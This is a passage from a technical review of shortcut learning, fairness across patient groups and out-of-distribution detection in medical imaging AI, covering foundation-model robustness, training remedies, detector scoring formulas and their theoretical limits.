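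The gap tended to be larger in networks whose internal features revealed more about the patient's group. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise a film with no disease. The correlation doesn't prove that shortcuts caused the whole gap, since a disease may also be harder to see in some groups than in others.

Several training methods nearly closed the gaps on new films from Boston, with little loss of AUROC. One of them, adversarial training, penalises a network if a second network can work out the patient's group from the first network's internal features. But the fairer networks often had larger differences in calibration between groups.

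Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but networks that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, they tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the correlation was positive but weak. The correlation was strongest, at 0.98, for fairness across ages in detecting fluid around the lungs.

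A network can stop being fair in a new setting because the change affects some groups more than others. One network trained at Stanford missed illness in men and women at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and by 0.8 for men.

Removing demographic information still helped on average. Across 42 external comparisons, adversarial training gave the smallest fairness gaps of the methods tested, and choosing the network that encoded the least about a patient's group worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. The paper reports p-values as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these advantages, which 42 comparisons cannot produce. The test seems to have counted 1,000 random resamples as separate observations, so the p-values are a poor measure of how dependable the advantages are.

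### Large pretrained models

Since these studies, many developers have moved to foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images and then adapted to particular tasks. There is some evidence that the broader training data weakens shortcuts, but shortcuts remain.

The most systematic tests are in pathology, where hospitals stain and scan tissue in different ways. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that biological features outweighed hospital-specific ones in only one of ten models, and only slightly. When the models misclassified a cancer, it was often because the image resembled images of other cancers from the same hospital. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 20 models in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025),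 these models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69).

Further training can make models more robust to differences in stain and scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised every tested model's robustness score by 0.048 to 0.366, with scores converging at around 0.9. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, several foundation models performed well with new stains and scanners, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied staining.

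Pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, is a standard test case for chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, and a network can learn to predict the diagnosis from the drain. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained models on X-rays in which drains usually accompanied a pneumothorax. They then tested the models on X-rays where the presence of a drain always matched the diagnosis, and on X-rays where it always contradicted the diagnosis.

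| Model | AUROC, drain matches diagnosis | AUROC, drain contradicts diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, an older type of network | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| MedSigLIP, a foundation model | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedImageInsight, a foundation model | 0.898 | 0.642 |

The DenseNet usually ranked healthy patients with a drain above ill patients without one. The foundation models relied on drains less, but still heavily. The difference may not be due entirely to pretraining, because Kina and Petersen retrained the whole DenseNet but only a small final part of each foundation model. The test sets were also small, at about 100 films.

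*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect in another pretrained model, MedCLIP. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without, compared with 0.940 and 0.770 for an older network in earlier work. However, the labels missed a drain in three of the five films that the researchers inspected.

### Remedies during training

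Ordinary training minimises the average error, which is why it favours the marker in the worked example. The picture changes when the patients at hospital A are split into four groups:

| Group | Share of patients | Error using the marker | Error using the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, marker | 47.5% | 0% | 15% |
| Ill, no marker | 2.5% | 100% | 15% |
| Healthy, no marker | 47.5% | 0% | 15% |
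| Healthy, marker | 2.5% | 100% | 15% |
| Average | | 5% | 15% |

One remedy is to balance the data by repeating the films from the two small groups 19 times. All four groups are then the same size, so the marker predicts nothing and the lesion becomes the better feature, but the network trains on the same few films repeatedly. A related method, Group DRO, reweights the groups during training to minimise the error of the group with the highest error. This favours the lesion, which has a worst-group error of 15%, compared with 100% for the marker.

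Other methods train for invariance, so that the network's features carry as little information as possible about the hospital or scanner. Adversarial training does this by minimising

L(disease) − λ · L(hospital)

where the first term is the error in predicting the disease, the second is a rival classifier's error in predicting the hospital from the same features, and λ sets the balance between them. In one case described in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), this kind of training cut the AUROC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUROC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several methods and got the best results by combining balanced data with training that separates the features for the disease from those for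 the shortcut.

Kina and Petersen correct the network's output without changing the network. In the worked example, 95% of patients with the marker are ill, so dividing their predicted odds of illness by 19 removes the marker's contribution. The predicted probability for the film with a marker and no lesion then drops from 77% to 15%, the correct figure for hospital B. When Kina and Petersen made a similar correction for chest drains, the DenseNet's AUROC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on films where the drain contradicted the diagnosis, and fell to 0.73 on films where it matched. The network had therefore learned something about the lung itself, but the drain's effect on its output had masked this.

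All these methods require someone to know the shortcut, or at least label the sites, in advance, which is a serious limitation. Kina and Petersen's correction even requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Nobody at Mount Sinai could have balanced the data for inverted colours before noticing them. Invariance training also fails when each source supplies only one class, as in the early COVID-19 datasets, because removing all information about the source would remove information about the diagnosis too.

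Some methods need less information. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. In the worked example, those would be the two small groups, and no one would have to label the marker. But JTT also gives extra weight to films that are mislabelled or hard to classify. In Kina and Petersen's DenseNet tests, JTT did worse than an adversarial method that used the drain labels, even though they also used those labels to tune JTT's settings.

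Better data collection avoids part of the problem. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases. If the proportions are also similar, the hospital no longer predicts the diagnosis, and developers don't need to know which tokens or image borders identify the hospital. Shortcuts within a hospital, such as which scanner was used at Mount Sinai, can remain.

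### When a correlated feature is good evidence

A model can be right to use features outside the lesion. Yang and colleagues point out that sex is a causal factor in breast cancer, so a model should weight it appropriately. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that the hospital or scanner may reflect how ill patients are or why doctors referred them, and that forcing a model to ignore it can discard useful information. If hospital A used the marker model only on its own patients and never changed how it assigned them to scanners, the model would make a third as many errors as the lesion model.

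This defence depends on the correlation staying stable, which the hospital would have to keep checking. Even if the correlation is stable, the feature may be useless for the decision at hand. Zech and colleagues note that a model that detects chest drains might work well at many hospitals, because doctors everywhere use drains to treat a collapsed lung. But a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis, and the model could miss a collapsed lung in a patient who arrives in the emergency department without a drain.

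## Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network returns an answer even when an input is unfamiliar, so any warning has to come from a separate calculation. A detector computes an out-of-distribution (OOD) score for each input and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. This follows a common convention in which a higher score means a less familiar input, but some papers reverse the sign.

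Developers usually set the threshold using in-distribution data alone, because they can't know which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. They might score 1,000 held-out chest X-rays of adults, sort the scores from low to high, and put the threshold at the 950th. The detector will then flag about 5% of familiar X-rays by mistake, but developers still won't know what share of children's X-rays it will catch.

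Hong and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution (OOD) detection from anomaly detection. In medicine, anomaly detection usually means learning what healthy scans look like in order to find disease, so the unusual scans are the ones doctors are looking for. An OOD detector flags inputs that are unsuitable for a network that has some other task.

### Scores from the network's output

The simplest score uses the softmax probability of the class that the network chose:

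s(x) = 1 − max p_k(x)

Here p_k(x) is the probability of class k. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed maximum softmax probability as a baseline for later methods in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The method assumes that a network is less confident about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones, but its confidence can be high for both. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. It usually gave real digits a higher one, so a high enough cutoff would still catch much of the noise.

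Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so this score ignores how large the logits are. Consider two inputs to a network with three classes:

| Logits | Top probability | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 2.41 |
| (6, 5, 4) | 0.67 | 6.41 |

The last column is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, a smooth version of the maximum. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use its negative, the energy, as the score:

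E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x))

where f_k(x) is the logit for class k. The energies are −2.41 and −6.41, so the first input counts as less familiar, although the softmax score is the same for both. The logarithm of the top probability equals the largest logit plus the energy, which is 2 − 2.41 = −0.41 for the first input and 6 − 6.41 = −0.41 for the second. The softmax score therefore cancels out the information that energy keeps. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a network gave top probabilities of 1.00 to a familiar photograph and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

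Energy can detect unfamiliar inputs if familiar ones produce larger logits. Training encourages this by raising the logit of the correct class and lowering the others, which reduces the energy once the correct logit dominates. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs is too strong, because the training loss doesn't fix the overall level of the energy. Adding 4 to every logit would change the energy but not the loss. Energy can also fail on extreme values. The largest logit of a ReLU network usually grows with the size of the input, so the patient record with a glucose value 18 times too large could look more familiar than a correct one.

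ODIN, a method from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps the softmax but divides the logits by a temperature T of up to 1,000. At the usual temperature of 1, the top probability depends mostly on the closest rival class. A photograph of a dog may get a modest top probability because dogs look like cats, even though "truck" is very unlikely. At high temperatures, the top probability depends on the average gap between the largest logit and all the others. This can reverse the order of two inputs:

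| Picture | Logits (dog, cat, truck) | Top probability, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dog | (6, 5, 0) | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Unfamiliar object | (4, 2, 2) | 0.79 | 0.38 |

ODIN also changes the image slightly before scoring it. It moves every pixel value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability S:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T))

The gradient ∇ measures how sensitive log S is to each pixel. The change raises log S by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of these sensitivities. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, so the change widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar ones. The detector then runs the network again and uses 1 − S(x̃; T) as the score.

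Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset on which they then tested the method. They report that the choice of tuning images seems to matter little, but a hospital may have no unfamiliar images to tune on. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) removes this requirement by choosing ε without any unfamiliar images.

### Distances between features

An essay scorer that outputs a single number has no class logits, so none of these scores apply to it. But its hidden layers still compute numbers, called features, and a detector can compare a new essay's features with those of the training essays.

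Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. Each cloud has its own centre μ_c, but all share a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest centre:

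s(x) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where h stands for the new input's features. The formula measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations.

Suppose a chest X-ray network has one class and two features, which track heart size and lung size. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because large people tend to have large organs. For a film with features (a, b), the score is (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36.

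| Film | Features | Ordinary distance from centre | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large heart, large lungs | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.4 |
| Large heart, small lungs | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 10 |

The film with small lungs is half as far from the centre in ordinary distance as the film with large lungs, but it is less typical because its combination of features is rare. If the features are Gaussian, about 11% of familiar films score higher than the film with large lungs, and only 0.7% score higher than the one with small lungs.

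Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by showing that if features do form such clouds, the correct class probabilities have exactly the form that a softmax classifier computes. But a softmax classifier's features need not form such clouds, and features from real classifiers have failed tests for normality, as Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*. When the assumption fails, an unfamiliar film can look familiar. If a class's training films come from two hospitals and form two separate clusters, the class's centre lies in the gap between them, and a film whose features fall there gets a score near zero although no training film resembles it.

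*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids assuming any shape. It scales every feature vector to length 1, computes the distance from the new input to each training example, and uses the k-th smallest distance as the score:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z is the scaled feature vector of the new input and z₍ₖ₎ is that of its k-th nearest training example. A film in the gap between two clusters now gets a high score. Using a k greater than 1 prevents a single odd training example from making an unusual input look familiar. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the same distance for every example in a reference dataset and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share exceed it.

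The nearest-neighbour method requires storing the features of all the training examples wherever the model runs, while the Mahalanobis method needs only the centres and one matrix. Neither can detect a difference that the features don't record. Li and colleagues stress that a classifier isn't trained to record differences that don't help with its task.

### Disagreement among networks

Networks that differ only in their random seed can agree on familiar data but disagree on unfamiliar data, as D'Amour and colleagues found with retinal images from a new camera. To use this in an ensemble, developers train several networks with different seeds, run all of them on each input, and use the spread of their outputs to score how unfamiliar the input is.

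Suppose two networks each give one film a 50% probability of pneumonia, but give another film 95% and 5%. The average is 50% for both films, so a score computed from the average is also the same for both. The standard deviation, however, is 0 for the first film and 45 percentage points for the second. Agreement on 50% suggests that the film is ambiguous, whereas disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

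Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. Monte Carlo dropout needs less because it runs a single network several times, switching off a different random set of units each time. Woodland and colleagues tried both methods on networks that outline the liver on MRI scans. They used either five networks or five passes through one network, and averaged the standard deviation over all the points in a scan.

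Disagreement within an ensemble helps detect unfamiliar inputs only when the networks make different mistakes. If hospital A's marker predicts the diagnosis in the training data, every network may rely on it, and they will then also agree at hospital B.

### Training with example outliers

Developers can also show the network some unfamiliar inputs during training. In a method called outlier exposure, they collect images that belong to none of the classes and, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, train the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for them. For a network with K classes, this amounts to minimising

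average of −log p_y(x) over training examples + λ · average of −(1/K) Σ log p_k(x) over outliers

The first term is the ordinary training loss, where y is the correct class. The second term, weighted by λ, is smallest when every class gets a probability of 1/K.

On unfamiliar images, the retina network's output tends to drift towards the share of disease in its training photographs, such as 10%. Outlier exposure moves the output towards 50% instead, so maximum softmax probability can detect the uncertainty.

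Liu and colleagues use outliers to separate energies instead. They add two penalties to the training loss:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

With margins of m_in = −20 and m_out = −5, for example, a training image with an energy of −12 receives a penalty of 8² = 64, and an outlier with the same energy receives one of 7² = 49. Training therefore pushes the energies of the two groups apart. Liu and colleagues took their outliers from a large collection of web images, after removing those that also appeared in the training data.

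The outliers must resemble the unfamiliar inputs that the network will receive in use, at least in the features that make them detectable. A hospital can foresee some of these, such as scans of the wrong body part, but it has no examples of a disease that nobody has described yet.

### Generative models and the likelihood paradox

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs, p(x), without labels. A detector could therefore flag inputs with a low density, using the score s(x) = −log p(x). This seems to fit the definition of an OOD input much better than a classifier's confidence does.

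Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that using density to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail badly. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the density it gave other images. They reported density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

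| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, used in training | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10, held out | 3.46 |
| House numbers | 2.39 |
| Constant images | 0.59 |

The model, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, gave a higher density to images of house numbers than to the photographs, though its training data contained no house numbers. The gap was 1.07 bits per pixel value. Since each image has 3,072 values, the density of a typical house number was about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high. The same happened with two other types of generative model, and with models trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers gave a lower density to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

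Nalisnick and colleagues trace the result to variance. Suppose a model learns that a pixel value follows a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The log density of a value x is a constant minus x²/8. For familiar values, x² averages 4, so the second term lowers the log density by 0.5 on average. For unfamiliar values with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1, x² averages 1, so the term lowers it by 0.125. The unfamiliar values have a higher log density on average because they stay closer to the peak of the distribution. The difference is small for one pixel value but adds up over thousands.

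Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs, but their pixel values vary less. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate formula that uses these variances to predict higher density for the house numbers, whatever the model's parameters. They could also raise the density of an image by making it greyer.

Images with a high density aren't necessarily common. If 3,072 pixel values each vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest for the image in which every value is average. But nearly all images drawn from this distribution lie about 55 units (the square root of 3,072) from that average image. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) notes that likelihoods don't show where the probability is concentrated. Some researchers therefore test whether an input is typical, and flag it if its density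 is unusually high or low.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) disputes the explanation behind this test, because that explanation assumes that house numbers could be samples from the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs. If they couldn't, a perfect model would assign them zero density, and the failure would come from errors in what the model learned. The objection is reasonable, since CIFAR-10 has no class for house numbers.

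Another remedy is the likelihood ratio, one of the detection methods in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026). It compares an image's density under the main model with its density under a second model that captures only general background patterns. Properties that make any image easy to predict, such as large areas of one colour, then tend to cancel out.

Reconstruction methods use a generative model to compress an image and rebuild it, or to add noise and then remove it, and score the image by the difference between the original x and the result x̂, such as ‖x − x̂‖². The assumption is that a model trained on familiar images will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, warn that models sometimes rebuild abnormal scans faithfully, which gives those scans a low score.

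### Adaptations for medical images

A network that outlines organs on three-dimensional scans can have too many features for the Mahalanobis formula. For one of Woodland and colleagues' liver networks, inverting the covariance matrix took about 2.6 hours and storing the result took 75.5 gigabytes. The average distance was about 1,200 for training scans but about 1.5 billion for test scans, both those where the network had outlined the liver well and those where it had not. The 337 training scans were far too few to estimate so large a matrix.

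Woodland and colleagues therefore reduce the number of features before the Mahalanobis calculation, which then takes seconds or minutes. One of their techniques, principal component analysis (PCA), keeps only the 2 to 256 directions in which the training features vary most. With PCA, the detector can miss a scan that is unusual only in a direction in which the training scans hardly varied. Another technique, UMAP, maps the features to fewer dimensions and is designed to keep neighbouring scans close together.

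They also changed what counts as OOD, labelling a scan OOD if the network's outline of the liver overlapped too little with an expert's, usually less than 95% on a standard measure. Their detector is therefore meant to find scans on which the network fails, wherever those scans come from.

RF-Deep concentrates on the part of the scan that matters for the task. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, designed it for a network that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. Such a network might receive an abdominal scan by mistake, or a chest scan in which a blood clot looks like a tumour. RF-Deep works as follows:

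1. The network outlines what it classifies as tumour.
2. The detector cuts out four cubes around the outlined regions, each 128 millimetres wide, with random offsets.
3. It takes the network's own features for each cube, from early layers as well as late ones, and averages them over the cube.
4. A random forest, which combines the votes of 1,000 decision trees, estimates the probability that each cube comes from an unfamiliar scan. The detector averages the four results.

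Developers train the forest on lung cancer scans and example outliers, and 20 outliers may be enough. This is a form of outlier exposure that leaves the original network unchanged. If the network outlines nothing, the detector has no cubes to examine. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan suggest treating an empty outline as a warning, because all the familiar patients have confirmed tumours. That wouldn't work in a screening programme, where most people have no tumour.

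Abdi and colleagues adapt diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, but skip the slow reconstruction. They add noise to a scan in five steps. At each step, the model estimates the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable. The score combines the size of the summed directions with the size of their summed changes from step to step:

s(x) = ‖Σ ε_t‖ + ‖Σ Δε_t‖

where ε_t is the model's estimate at step t and Δε_t is its rate of change, leaving out the powers in the original formula. The detector flags a scan if its score is rare among familiar validation scans. The same diffusion model can serve several kinds of medical image, because only the record of familiar scores has to change. In some of their tests, the familiar images were healthy and the unfamiliar ones diseased, which Hong and colleagues would call anomaly detection.

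A nearest-neighbour detector needs the training data or its features at the hospital, which privacy rules or commercial interests may prevent. In *DIsoN*, Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by training a new network for each scan, solely to distinguish it from the training images. The number of training rounds needed indicates how familiar the scan is, because unfamiliar scans are easier to distinguish and need fewer rounds.

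The hospital holds the scan and the developer holds the training images. In each round, both train a copy of the network on their own data, and the developer combines the copies:

new parameters = 0.8 · developer's parameters + 0.2 · hospital's parameters

The hospital and the developer exchange only parameters, which keeps their data private. Training stops when the network has recognised the scan in five consecutive checks and correctly classifies at least 85% of the training images. Wagner and colleagues randomly crop and flip the scan during training so that the network doesn't just memorise it. They also compare the scan only with training images of its predicted class, so that an ordinary pneumonia film doesn't stand out among healthy ones. The method requires a connection between the hospital and the developer, and a separate training run for every scan the hospital checks.

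### Scores for language models

A language model generates an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for each. The simplest score for an answer of n tokens is the average negative log probability:

s = −(1/n) Σ log p(token i)

For a four-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.3, the average negative log-probability is 0.40, equivalent to a typical probability of 67% per token. This score reflects uncertainty about wording as well as content. For example, a model may divide its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which makes both answers look uncertain even though they are the same diagnosis.

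Measuring agreement among repeated answers avoids this problem. A user asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers by meaning. The score is the share of answers outside the largest group, so if eight of the ten give the same diagnosis, the score is 0.2. This resembles an ensemble, but all the answers come from one model. If the model has learned a misconception, it may give the same wrong answer ten times, for a score of zero. A familiar question can also get a high score if it has several good answers.

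A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works even when the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. But the model generates the percentage the same way it generates any other text, so the user has to check how well calibrated the percentages are on questions with known answers.

These scores measure uncertainty about the answer and don't directly show whether the question is unfamiliar. Developers with access to the model can score the question itself by measuring how badly the model predicts its text. This score is based on likelihood and may have the same flaw as it does with images, because repetitive text is easy to predict whatever its subject. Developers can also compute the nearest-neighbour distance between the question's features and those of a reference set. A clinic that doesn't know what the training data contain could use the questions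 it has already tested the model on as the reference set. A large distance would then mean that the question is unlike the tested ones, even if the training data contained many similar texts.

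## How far detection can be trusted

Most of these detectors reuse a network trained only to tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues argue that such a network is unsuited to finding unfamiliar inputs, and that a better scoring formula will not fix this. In tests on medical data, detectors are nearly perfect at some tasks, such as catching misfiled scans, and no better than chance at others.

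### Why detectors may answer the wrong question

The argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier for features that separate its own classes. It has no reason to record anything else about an input.
2. An unfamiliar input can therefore have the same features as a familiar one, or features that place it firmly in one of the known classes.
3. The distance to the training features shows whether an input's features are unusual. The network's uncertainty shows whether it is hard to choose between the known classes.
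4. Neither shows whether the input comes from a different distribution.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are

odds = π / (1 − π) · p_out(x) / p_in(x)

where π is the share of unfamiliar inputs among all those the network receives, and p_in and p_out are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Familiar examples contain information about p_in only.

In a simple demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of new pictures correctly. They then showed it pictures of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, because nothing in the training had required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

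They also estimated how much information is missing from the features of larger networks. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no hospital has. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the two on the harder collections. For the largest network, which had been pretrained on images from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC was still more than five points below perfect.

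Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call this shortfall irreducible for any detector that uses those features, because a linear classifier may miss a difference that a more flexible one would find. In Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's tests on lung scans, a linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.928 at detecting scans with blood clots, and a random forest using the same features reached 0.958.

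Even when a network's features differ between familiar and unfamiliar images, detection depends on which features the detector uses. Li and colleagues raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average by keeping only the most useful directions in feature space. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others.

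Uncertainty scores can be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. Photographs that show several objects are familiar but hard to label, and the scores separated them from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Close-ups of striped textures were unfamiliar, but their uncertainty scores were as low as those of familiar images.

The usual remedies are only partly effective. Disagreement among networks reflects a lack of training data, so it shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as common. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, a detector based on this kind of uncertainty got worse with more training data. Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but lowered the network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than ten points. Adding a class for "anything else" worked only for inputs similar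 to the examples in that class. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It identified bottles as unfamiliar, but not hamsters.

Even a perfect model of the familiar data can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than an inaccurate one. Suppose familiar values follow a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar values follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 2. A model with the correct mean of 0 flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the mean at −100 in effect flags the larger values and has an AUROC of 0.92. The inaccurate model detects better only because the unfamiliar values happen to be larger on average, which nobody could have learned from the familiar ones.

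The argument establishes that these detectors can fail, but it leaves open how often they do.

### What a detector can learn from familiar data

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when a detector trained only on familiar examples can get close to the lowest possible error, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. They proved that in several settings it cannot, however many examples it is trained on.

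The main difficulty is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and unfamiliar ones between 1 and 3, so an input between 1 and 2 could be either. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the best policy is to accept every input between 1 and 2, which gives an error rate of 5%. If 90% are unfamiliar, accepting them gives an error rate of 45%, and flagging them gives 5%. The training examples look the same in both cases, so no procedure can choose correctly in both.

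*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection is guaranteed to be learnable for standard, fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee has no practical value.

The positive results need stronger assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection is learnable if a gap of a known minimum size separates the familiar inputs from the unfamiliar ones. In the simplest case, a nearest-neighbour detector accepts an input if it lies within that minimum distance of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all familiar ones.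 Without the gap, detection is still learnable if the densities vary smoothly and the two kinds of input don't overlap.

A clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar images is plausible when one set is chest X-rays and the other is photographs of the retina, but not when the sets are X-rays of adults and children, since a film of a 17-year-old may look just like one of an 18-year-old. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ in content and style, and that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. These are worst-case results, so a detector can still do well on the unfamiliar inputs that a particular hospital receives, even with no guarantee that it would do well on others.

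### Unfamiliar or wrong?

The best reply to all this is that a clinic needs to know when the network will be wrong, not where a scan came from. Guérin and colleagues' idea of a network's scope, the set of inputs it answers correctly, supports this view.

A network can answer correctly on an unfamiliar input. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan trained their tumour-outlining network on contrast-enhanced scans from Siemens machines, and it was about as accurate on scans from another manufacturer's machines and on scans without contrast. A detector that flagged every scan from a new scanner would send these good outlines to a doctor for no benefit. The researchers avoid this by counting such scans as in-distribution, which is sensible, but it means they have already decided which differences matter.

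Networks can also be wrong about familiar inputs, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag those errors. Gutbrod and colleagues' network for recognising Alzheimer's disease had an F1 score of 0.74 on held-out scans from its own training distribution; a score of 1 would mean no missed cases and no false positives.

The reply passes both tests and also answers part of the argument against uncertainty scores. If a network is unsure about a faint shadow on an ordinary adult's film, a warning is useful even though the network is familiar with such films.

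But predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs is no easier than detecting those inputs. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a network to name the instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. When it answered "grasper", its average confidence was 79% for familiar images and 94% for robotic instruments in kidney operations on pigs. Its training data could not show how reliable that answer would be for the robotic instruments.

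Knowing that a patient is unfamiliar to the network is also somewhat useful as a warning in itself, because an error rate measured on familiar patients may not apply to anyone else. In a University of Amsterdam thesis, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) examined models that predict falls and models used to compare intensive-care units, and found that both made worse predictions for out-of-distribution patients. And if an unfamiliar scan shows a disease that the network has no label for, any diagnosis it gives will be wrong.

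A clinic should judge a detector by how many of the network's errors it catches and how many correct answers it flags along with them. Most published tests instead measure how well a detector separates two datasets.

### Which scores work on medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues' OpenMIBOOD is the broadest such test for medical images, with 24 detectors and 14 datasets. It uses three networks: one that recognises dividing cells on tissue slides, and the ones for surgical instruments and Alzheimer's disease. The table gives the AUROC of selected detectors on near and far inputs.

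| Score | Cells, near / far | Instruments, near / far | Brain scans, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| ViM (features and logits) | 0.63 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.55 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis, one late layer | 0.63 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.62 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.38 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.78 |
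| Energy | 0.57 / 0.84 | 0.40 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.70 |

Scores based on features did much better than those based on the network's output. Averaged over the three sets of near inputs, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.53 and energy had 0.49, both close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

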